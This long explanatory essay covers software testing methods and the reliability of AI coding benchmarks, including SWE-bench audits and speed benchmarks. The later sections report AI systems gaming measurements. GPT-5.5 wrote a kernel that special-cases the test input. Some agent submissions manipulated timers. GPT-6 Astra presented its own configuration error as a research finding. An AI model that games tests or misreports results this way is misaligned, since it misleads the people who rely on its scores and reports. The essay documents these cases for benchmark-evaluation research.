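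Nachiappan Nagappan, one of Kochhar's co-authors, had already found at Microsoft that coverage was not the best predictor of failures after release. *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Chang's article for Microsoft Research, gives two of Nagappan's reasons. The tests may miss the small part of the code that customers use most, and complex code is harder to test than simple code with the same coverage.

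Comparing parts of a single product removes some of the differences between teams and users. Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density*, did this for SAP HANA, a database with several million lines of code. They took 16,215 bug fixes from one year and checked whether any test had run the code that each fix changed. In 70 of 72 periods of about five days each, covered code got less than the proportional share of fixes expected if coverage made no difference.

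SAP keeps its coverage figures secret, so the size of the effect is unclear. Bach and colleagues cautiously counted ambiguous cases as covered, which put 62% of the fixes in covered code, so coverage must have been somewhat higher than that. For 51% of the fixes, a test had definitely run some of the code in question without detecting the bug. The tests may not have caused the difference. Uncovered code often handles rare errors, such as running out of memory, and such code is hard both to write correctly and to test.

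### Surviving mutants in code review at Google

Google shows its developers individual mutants instead of a score. When a developer sends a change to colleagues for review, a tool creates at most one mutant in each changed line that tests already run. It then shows the developer and reviewers up to seven surviving mutants per file. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and the developer can click "Not useful".

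In the shop example, a reviewer who knew the free-shipping rule would see that the surviving `>=` mutant is the correct program. A programmer working alone to raise her score might instead write the test that asserts 5.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why Google doesn't calculate a total score. Calculating one would take too much computing at a company that runs 500 million tests a day, and developers would find the number hard to act on. Many surviving mutants aren't worth testing, such as one that only changes what the program writes to a log. Google used developers' feedback to write rules that leave such mutants out. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), the share of mutants that developers considered worth testing rose from 15% to 89%.

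Petrović and colleagues then used almost 15 million mutants from six years to study whether developers who kept seeing mutants changed how they tested. For each of 446,604 files, they counted how often the tool had reported mutants during earlier changes. The higher that count, the more test code developers changed along with the file, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between the count and the average amount of test code. In projects that used only coverage, the correlation was −0.24. New mutants were less likely to survive in files with many earlier reports, which suggests that developers had begun to write stronger tests without waiting for the tool's reports.

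Google didn't randomly assign projects to mutation testing or to the coverage-only comparison group; each project chose. The researchers found that neither larger changes nor a push for more coverage explained the results, but teams that choose mutation testing may care more about tests and might have improved without it. The clearest evidence comes from single reviews, where the median number of surviving mutants fell from one at the start to zero at the end, so developers did act on the mutants they were shown.

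To find out whether the extra tests could stop real bugs, the researchers looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed. In the faulty code, they generated every mutant they could on the lines that the fix later changed. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, at least one mutant passed the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. That is close to the 73% in the laboratory study of Java faults. If the developer had seen that mutant when writing the faulty code, they might have written the missing test.

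The 70% is better read as an upper limit on what the tool could have prevented, because the researchers knew which lines would turn out to be faulty and a developer doesn't. They inspected 50 of the bugs that had no such mutant. For 23, they could think of no suitable kind of mutant, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or the specification. More kinds of mutant might have matched the other 27, but some of those kinds would quadruple the number of mutants.

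### Mutants for a particular worry at Meta

Google's tool makes the same five kinds of change in all code. Meta has tried mutants that imitate one kind of failure. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called ACH. An engineer describes a concern, such as a past privacy bug, and a language model rewrites part of a program to contain a similar bug. If the existing tests still pass, the model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. It then writes a test, which the system keeps only if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

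In late 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes and obtained 571 tests. Almost half of these, 277, ran no new lines of code, so a tool that keeps only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but they thought only 36% of the tests they rated were possibly or definitely related to privacy. They accepted many of the others for covering a tricky case or adding coverage. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp's only 50 of 91, although WhatsApp's engineers rated the tests as slightly more relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because the teams have different cultures. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the tests, and it doesn't show whether the tests later catch any bugs.

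### Tests that are supposed to fail

Meta calls regression tests like those from ACH "hardening" tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) describes the research behind the term. A "catching" test instead passes on the old version of a program and fails on a proposed new version before it goes live.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to generate such tests for changes that another tool had flagged as risky. In the most successful, a language model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways the change could go wrong. The model then turns each risk into a mutant of the old version and writes tests to detect the mutants. The system runs those tests on the new version.

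| How the system generated tests | Tests | Share that passed on the old version and failed on the new one | Share of changes with such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test that passes on the old version | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Tests that kill ordinary ACH mutants | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Tests that treat the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Tests based on the purpose and risks of the change | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

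Most of these failures are false alarms, often because the programmer meant to change the behaviour. The shop's bad test at 50 would cause a false alarm when somebody corrected the comparison. Meta uses fixed rules and language models to discard likely false alarms, which reduced the work of human reviewers by about 70%. The reviewers then decide which remaining failures to raise with the engineer who made the change.

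The engineer doesn't have to read the test. In the shop, the engineer might get a message that shipping for an order of 50 used to cost 5 dollars and is now free, and judge whether that change is expected. The engineer then acts as the oracle and can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

In September and October 2025, the researchers contacted 41 engineers in this way. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. That rate of about one in five applies only to failures that people had already selected. We also can't tell how many of the eight bugs engineers would have caught some other way, because there was no comparison set of similar changes without these tests. But a count of serious bugs stopped before release is much closer to what a company wants to know than a mutation score. The method would have missed the shop's original fault, because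 no earlier version of the program charged the right amount at 50.

### A chip designer with as many testers as designers

Until 2013, Luu worked at Centaur, a small company that designed processors compatible with Intel's. It had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers, and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. Around 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests. The rest repeated old tests, most of which had once found a bug. A full run of the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. One or two engineers sorted the new failures into real bugs and false alarms.

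Centaur's staff wrote almost no tests by hand, and they reviewed code only when somebody wanted help with a tricky part. Luu says the company released fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. A group once reviewed all the code as an experiment, and he recalls that they found only a few bugs.

Testing took about 55% of all effort. Half the engineers tested full time, and for about a tenth of the year everyone stopped adding features and looked for bugs (0.9 × 50% + 10%). Luu thinks this is about twice the share at a traditional software company, while the typical software company ships perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person.

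Luu thinks the biggest difference is that testing was a career at Centaur. Test engineers had the same pay scale, prospects and prestige as designers, and some spent decades improving their skills. At software companies, he has often heard that the people who wrote the code can test it best, and that programmers get lazy if someone else tests for them. He accepts that this is partly true, but says it ignores what specialists learn. In an older essay, he argues that it makes sense to test software less because its bugs are easier to fix, but that most of the difference in methods comes from "cultural path dependence", meaning habits that each industry inherited from its past.

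### Culture or cost

Some evidence supports Luu's view. He has sat down with several programmers for an hour or less to write a fuzzer, and says that all of them kept using the technique. Others who tried random testing after talking to him immediately found bugs in their own software, and two found bugs in major web browsers. If programmers want these bugs fixed and the technique takes so little effort, habit is a more likely reason for not using it than the effort required. But these programmers were willing to try it, and the reports come from Luu, who recommends it.

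Studies at Microsoft also suggest that the way people work matters. Chang reports that teams at Microsoft and IBM that wrote tests before the code had 60% to 90% fewer defects for the same amount of code than comparable teams, but took 15% to 35% longer. *The influence of organizational structure on software quality*, by Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili, found that facts about the organisation, such as how many groups had worked on a part, were better than coverage or complexity at predicting which parts of Windows Vista were prone to failure. That doesn't prove the organisation caused the failures, since a difficult part may need more groups. The study also wasn't about testers' careers.

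The cost of a hardware fault is a strong alternative explanation. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel couldn't correct the chips it had already sold, and it took a $475 million charge, mostly to replace them. When one fault can cost that much, a company may save money by putting half its effort into testing. A company that can correct its website in an afternoon may be right to test less. The cost of faults may even have created the culture, because a chip maker has good reason to pay testers well.

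This explanation also fits software whose failures are expensive. Luu says that most teams he knows that are serious about reliability, such as those that build reliable databases, test roughly the way Centaur did. Sion and April point out that standards for critical software require people independent of the developers to verify it.

Processors also have unusually precise specifications. The instruction set defines what almost every instruction must do, so testers can write a reference program and compare its results with the chip's on any random input. Many applications have no specification precise enough for this. Luu replies that people have named many kinds of software they thought this approach wouldn't suit, and that it has worked on every one he has tried. However, finding bugs in such software is easier than matching Centaur's low rate of released bugs.

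That rate comes from one former employee's memory, more than a decade later. Centaur sold far fewer chips than Intel, so fewer people could run into its bugs. Because the company did many things differently, we can't tell from its record whether the careers, the machines or the extra effort made the difference. Luu also writes that it is hard to separate the effect of attitude from that of effort. Habit probably explains some of software's lag, but the evidence doesn't show that habit explains most of it.

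### Random testers written by AI

AI has made it much easier to try random testing. In June 2026, Luu reported that when he asks a language model to write a fuzzer, it finds real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes. But he found that these fuzzers leave out basic cases that a person would test even in a hurry. The models are poor at deciding how to vary the inputs, and when he tells them what to vary, they combine the variations badly.

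In the shop, such a fuzzer might rarely try orders near 50, but it could still find plenty of bugs elsewhere if nobody had tested the program much before. Finding bugs quickly therefore doesn't show that a fuzzer is thorough.

People's opinions of ordinary AI-written tests similarly depend on their starting point. When Luu looked into why some people praised these tests, he found that those people had done essentially no testing before. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes the models' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". If Chu is right, reviewers could accept more AI-written tests without the tests finding more bugs.

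Even so, Luu finds that fuzzing usually works better than asking a model to look for bugs directly. On average, it finds the first bug sooner, finds more bugs and raises fewer false alarms. He reduces false alarms further by having several agents check each bug independently. He hasn't managed to build a system that reliably finds the gaps in its own tests, so he supplies outside information. One of his systems starts with a customer's support ticket, proposes a fix for a person to review, and tries to extend the random tests so that they would have found the bug. It has found real bugs and improved the tests, but it can't start until a customer runs into a problem.

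## How often benchmark tests misjudge AI-written code

Luu's system can improve its tests whenever a support ticket shows a gap. But the tests in an AI coding benchmark have to be chosen in advance, and every model's score then depends on them.

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is one of the most widely used benchmarks. Each of its tasks comes from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The model doesn't see the tests, which include some that fail on the old code but should pass once the issue is resolved, and some that already pass and should continue to. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model solves a task only if every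 test passes. Its score is the share of tasks it solves.

SWE-bench judges a model's patch with tests written by the developers who originally resolved the issue. They wrote those tests to check their own solution, which benchmark makers call the *gold patch*, so the tests can accept wrong patches from a model and reject correct ones.

### From two kinds of error to one score

Suppose that a share c of a model's solutions is correct, and that the tests reject a share r of the correct solutions and accept a share a of the wrong ones. Then:

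pass rate = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

In this example, 60% of solutions are correct (c = 0.60), and the tests reject 5% of correct solutions (r = 0.05) and accept 40% of wrong ones (a = 0.40). Out of 100 solutions, the tests accept 57 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. The benchmark score is therefore 73%, although only 60% of the solutions are correct. Of the 73 accepted solutions, 16 (22%) are wrong.

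This 22% is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. It differs from a, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, which is 40% here. The 22% depends on the model as well as the tests, so the table shows different values for three models with the same r and a.

| Correct solutions | Score on the benchmark | Wrong solutions among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 63% |
| 60% | 73% | 22% |
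| 90% | 89.5% | 4.5% |

The table also shows that test errors shrink the differences between models. With these tests, a model with no correct solutions would score 40% and a perfect one 95%, so 10 points of real improvement raise the score by only 5.5 points.

The two errors can also cancel out, so a score can be accurate even when the tests are poor. If r were 0.30 and a were 0.45, the model with 60 correct solutions would score 60%, but 18 of its 60 accepted solutions would be wrong.

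If r and a were known and the same for every model, anyone could calculate c from a score, and the scores would rank the models correctly even without that calculation. Estimating r and a requires another way of finding out which solutions are correct. Auditors have done this by writing more tests and by having people or other models read the code.

### Adding tests to old benchmarks

In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI had published two years earlier. Their system, EvalPlus, generated new inputs and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. With 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

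A patch to a large project is harder to test than a short function. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked the tests in two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that software developers had checked for OpenAI). A language model read each issue, the code and the existing tests, then wrote new tests. The researchers ran the new tests on the project with the gold patch and again with an AI-written patch. When the results differed, two researchers examined the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests had missed something.

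One issue was a request to make a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both lists of numbers, x and y. An AI-written patch removed the missing values from each list separately and reported an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

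The new tests showed that the original tests were too weak in 36 tasks. In those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 Lite patches (28%) and 92 of the 584 Verified patches (16%) that had passed the original tests. The rates for the whole benchmark are lower, because these percentages cover only tasks where the researchers had found a weakness.

SWE-bench also accepted some incorrect patches because its software often misread the log of test results, rather than because the tests were weak. When one log entry ran over two lines, for example, the software took the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of the test. Correcting such mistakes exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. Weak tests and misread logs together accounted for 345 wrongly accepted patches, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified, with some patches affected by both. Removing them changed the rank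 of 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% of those on the Verified one.

### Strengthening tests with coverage and mutants

Boxi Yu, who led that work, found many more errors with a different team in March 2026. Their paper, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), re-examined 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard.

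Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages. In the coverage stage, the model writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the tests that came with it. It then generalizes tests that are too specific to the gold patch, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message. Next, the system traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests to run any of those lines that the current tests miss.

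In the mutation stage, the model writes mutants of the gold patch, which here are plausible patches that pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the gold patch. If a mutant behaves differently but still passes, the tests have a gap that allows false acceptances, and the model writes a test to close it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails, a test is too strict and causes false rejections, so the model loosens it.

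One task was to change how Django, a system for building websites, starts a database's client program, so that the password goes into an environment variable. Environment variables must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but the original test only tried the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches left out the conversion and passed that test, but failed a new one whose password was not text. Like the shop's orders of 80 and 20, "secret" runs the faulty line without triggering the fault.

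Whether all 25 patches were wrong is debatable. The request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and a developer might think that nobody should use one. The patches count as wrong here because the gold patch is the standard, and they might have counted as correct under a different gold patch.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right about every patch, 37.8% of this agent's solutions were wrong, and the old tests accepted wrong solutions to 16.6% of the tasks. The old tests would then have accepted 44% of the agent's wrong solutions (a = 44%), and 21% of the solutions they accepted would have been wrong.

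The second-place agent's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, and the benchmark's tests had accepted only 35% of its incorrect solutions. It moved up to first, while the former leader dropped to fifth. The false acceptance rate therefore varies enough between agents to change their ranking, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct the leaderboard.

Most of the improvement came from simply writing more tests. The model's initial tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, mutants still led to useful tests when coverage no longer could.

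### Checking the new tests

Stricter tests may also reject correct patches, which would make 19.8% too high. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. For 53 tasks, the tests still required something that only the gold patch did, so the researchers corrected them before calculating the results above. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections. However, the researchers who inspected the tests had also built the system.

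They also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Only 14 had simpler mistakes, such as the wrong data type or a wrong boundary, as in the shop example.

### Tests that reject correct patches

The SWE-ABS audit started from patches that had passed, so it could not measure how many correct patches the original tests had rejected. OpenAI examined tasks that models failed.

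In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers check tasks from the original SWE-bench. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), they flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the description left too much out. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this check. The research group Epoch AI was then confident that only 5% to 10% of them were flawed.

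In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for something that wasn't in the task description.

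An example of the first problem comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A correct solution that named the function differently would fail before any test ran. An example of the second comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original developers fixed three issues at once, so the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

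The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that models found hard, which are more likely to be flawed. The flawed tasks in that group number 82, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may contain more. Even 16% is well above the earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was *contamination*, meaning that models' training data included the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for one task when given part of its description. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes.

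Contamination makes the false rejection rate depend on the model. Suppose two models each solve 60% of tasks correctly and the tests accept no wrong solutions. The tests reject 20% of the first model's correct solutions but only 10% of the second's, because the second has memorized some of the names the tests require. The first model then scores 48% and the second 54%, although neither is better at programming.

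### What maintainers would accept

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

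The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the automated tests.

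Only part of that half is false acceptance. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were wordy or ignored the project's style. Tests aren't meant to detect bad style. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR says its result doesn't show a basic limit on what the models can do.

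To look for false rejections, METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that its model struggled with. The two figures also measure different things, because a task with an unfair test doesn't always produce a false rejection. A patch may happen to pass the unfair test, or it may be wrong anyway and fail a fair one.

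### The benchmark that was supposed to replace it

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one several times, with access to the project so they could run tests and check whether the surrounding code made the requirements clear. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, which is 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The 445 tasks that the filter passed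 did not get the same depth of review, so more of the benchmark may be broken.

The flaws included tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, and descriptions that omitted requirements or misled the model. The human reviewers chose tests that checked too little as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher chose them for 4.1%. If every broken task had rejected all correct solutions, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the score of 80.3% means models pass many broken tasks. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or submitted incomplete solutions that the tests accepted.

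Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge solutions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

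If these numbers are a and r, a model that solves 60% of tasks correctly would score 49% on SWE-Bench Pro and 59% on DeepSWE, so SWE-Bench Pro would make models look worse than they are. The SWE-ABS audit suggests that it makes them look better. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

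They can't both be right about the same solutions, because false acceptance can't raise a score by more than *a*, which is 8.5 points here. The models and tasks were different, which may explain part of the gap. Datacurve's AI judge may also have overlooked mistakes that a targeted test would expose, or some of the strengthened tests may have rejected correct patches. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

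DeepSWE avoids some known causes of error. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks with hand-written tests that check what the program does, regardless of how the code is written. Models are less likely to have seen the solutions because nobody has added them to the public projects. *Multi-step SWE* also checks programs only from the outside, for example through their commands or the files they produce, and defines correct behaviour using material that existed before the benchmark. Its developers tried to trick their own tests and closed the gaps they found.

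Flaws are still common in other benchmarks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch AI's latest reviews had rated one AI benchmark as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

### Grading by hand

Epoch AI has also graded AI work as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their own workplace, such as designing a chart, building an interactive data tool and planning an experiment. People graded the results against a list of requirements. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would still have needed revision or been unacceptable if a human employee had submitted it.

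In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have accepted this.

The following month, Hong (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models in the title lead Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

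This shows that models that score best on benchmarks can still have shortcomings that people notice when they judge the whole piece of work. It doesn't give a false acceptance rate for coding tests. Much of the work wasn't programming, the October round had only 11 tasks, and the models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

### How contests measure their tests

Programming contests let us measure a and r more directly. A contest site such as Codeforces publishes a problem with exact rules for the input and output, and thousands of people may submit programs. The site tests each submission and labels it right or wrong. In many contests, participants can also look for inputs that break one another's programs, which exposes mistakes that the organisers' tests missed. The site thus collects many right and wrong programs for the same problem.

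Anyone who writes a new test suite for that problem can run it on the pool. If the pool has 400 right programs and 600 wrong ones, and the suite rejects 8 of the right ones and accepts 30 of the wrong ones, then r is 2% and a is 5%. A mutation score resembles the second measurement, but the wrong programs in the pool contain mistakes that people really made, and the right ones show whether the tests are too strict. In 2025, Zihan Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million labelled submissions to evaluate the tests in CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems.

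If the shop's shipping rule were a contest problem, some entrants would certainly write `>` instead of `>=`. The pool would then include programs that mishandle an order of exactly 50, and a suite with orders of 80 and 20 would accept them all. The programmer would learn that her tests were weak without having to suspect a fault at 50 herself.

The measurement depends on correct labels, and the contest's own tests may have accepted some wrong programs. Using contest problems doesn't guarantee good tests either. *Every benchmark is broken* describes an AI benchmark by former olympiad medallists that drew on Codeforces problems. Its public tests differed from the site's and accepted some incorrect solutions.

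Ordinary software has no such pools, because a project usually resolves an issue once, leaving one correct patch and perhaps a few abandoned attempts. Contest problems also specify exactly what the program must print, whereas two correct patches for the same issue can use different names and handle cases the issue doesn't mention differently. SWE-ABS had to create its own pool from mutants, treating those that behave differently from the gold patch as wrong programs and those that behave the same as right ones.

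AI agents now supply the submissions that were missing. The SWE-ABS audit has 11,041 patches, about 22 for each task, counting only those that passed. But reliable labels are scarce. To estimate an a of about 40% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a benchmark maker would need a random sample of about 370 solutions that people had confirmed to be wrong. Estimating an r of about 5% with the same precision would take a random sample of about 73 that people had confirmed to be correct.

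That is feasible for a benchmark as a whole, since METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Building a separate pool for each of 500 tasks, as a contest does for each problem, would take hundreds of times as much work. The reviewers would also need to judge behaviour separately from style, because METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches their own projects had already accepted.

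## What happens when AI code is optimised against speed or tests

A benchmark that accepts some wrong programs gives a misleading score. It also changes the programs themselves when a coding agent keeps revising its work until the score is good enough, or when a company uses the score to train a model. Both processes keep whatever scores well, including code that scores well only because of a weakness in the measurement.

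### How benchmarks score faster code

Speed benchmarks for AI check that code is correct before they count its speed. KernelBench, from 2025, has 250 problems about *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. A model gets code written with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark runs both versions on random inputs and rejects the replacement if the outputs differ by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, it calculates the speed-up by dividing PyTorch's time by the kernel's.

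Other benchmarks ask an agent to speed up part of a large project. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine widely used software libraries, and in each task an expert had already made the code faster. The agent gets the old code and a script that needs to run faster. Its patch must pass correctness tests, and the benchmark then compares it with the expert's:

speed-up ratio = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up

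If the expert made the script four times as fast and the agent made it three times as fast, the ratio is 0.75. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that, in a random sample of 100 of these tasks, the expert's median speed-up was 3.57-fold and the median length of the change was 20 lines.

SWE-fficiency's correctness tests cover the code the expert changed. An agent may speed up the script by changing different code, which the tests may not run.

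### A kernel 374 times as fast

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the KernelBench problems. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct one counted. Under the usual rules, kernels by the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch.

One KernelBench problem was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The benchmark's random inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equals the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's dimensions and, when they matched, returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed with a 374-fold speed-up. It ran a correct version of ReLU on inputs of other dimensions, so varying only the dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut.

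Like the shop's tests at 80 and 20, KernelBench's inputs did not include the case that would have revealed the fault. Zhang and colleagues added three versions of each input, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The inputs multiplied by −1 exposed more incorrect kernels than either of the other two versions.

They also made the comparison with PyTorch fairer. Recent Nvidia GPUs have circuits for multiplying matrices, and a programmer can make PyTorch use them by adding one line of code, which makes the results slightly less precise. KernelBench had left them off for PyTorch, so a kernel could appear much faster just by using them. After both corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch.

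The fairer comparison caused most of that drop. It alone changed the result on 21.2% of the problems, and the new tests alone changed it on 11.6%. The new tests had the most effect on the simplest problems, where they reduced the average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17. The fairer comparison then reduced it to 0.90.

GPT-5.5 can still write fast kernels. Its kernels for the middle difficulty level were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch in a number format for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default. The models also could not time their kernels and revise them, as a coding agent could.

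An earlier paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its test inputs were too limited.

### Why a speed score depends on the tests

A program that skips work usually runs faster, so optimising for speed favours leaving out anything the tests don't check. Suppose the shop's nightly batch takes 25 seconds, including 3 seconds to check that each order has a valid address, and no test includes an invalid address. Deleting the check would make the batch 1.14 times as fast, and every test would still pass. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest is likely to find a gap like this in the tests, even if it isn't looking for one.

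Some submissions exploit the measurement. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions by agents (14.5% of the total) after automatic checks and a language model's review of the code. Some of these used less precise arithmetic than the task required, and others made the timer report too short a time.

Even a correct kernel that runs faster on its own may not speed up the program that uses it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in its appendix in which three models optimised 43 kernels over 100 steps each. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster on its own but training a complete AI model with it was no faster or failed. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

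Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as *reward hacking*, raising a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure. But Amdahl's law could explain some of them without reward hacking. If a kernel takes up very little of the training time, normal variation in timing could hide the benefit of even a large speed-up.

### What one failure should cost

A benchmark also has to decide how much a wrong program lowers the overall score. SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as if the agent had changed nothing, so the speed-up ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up. It then takes the harmonic mean of the ratios over all N tasks:

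score = N / (1/ratio₁ + 1/ratio₂ + … + 1/ratioₙ)

Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails one on which the expert achieved a 1,000-fold speed-up. The 497 tasks add 497 to the denominator and the failed one adds 1,000, so the score drops from 1 to 498/1,497, or 0.33.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that real scores behave in much the same way, using public results for eight models as of 30 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks but scored only 0.155, while Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 212 and came first with 0.225. Depending on the model, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. When they limited how much any one task could lower the score, Opus 4.6 moved to first and six of the eight models changed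 rank.

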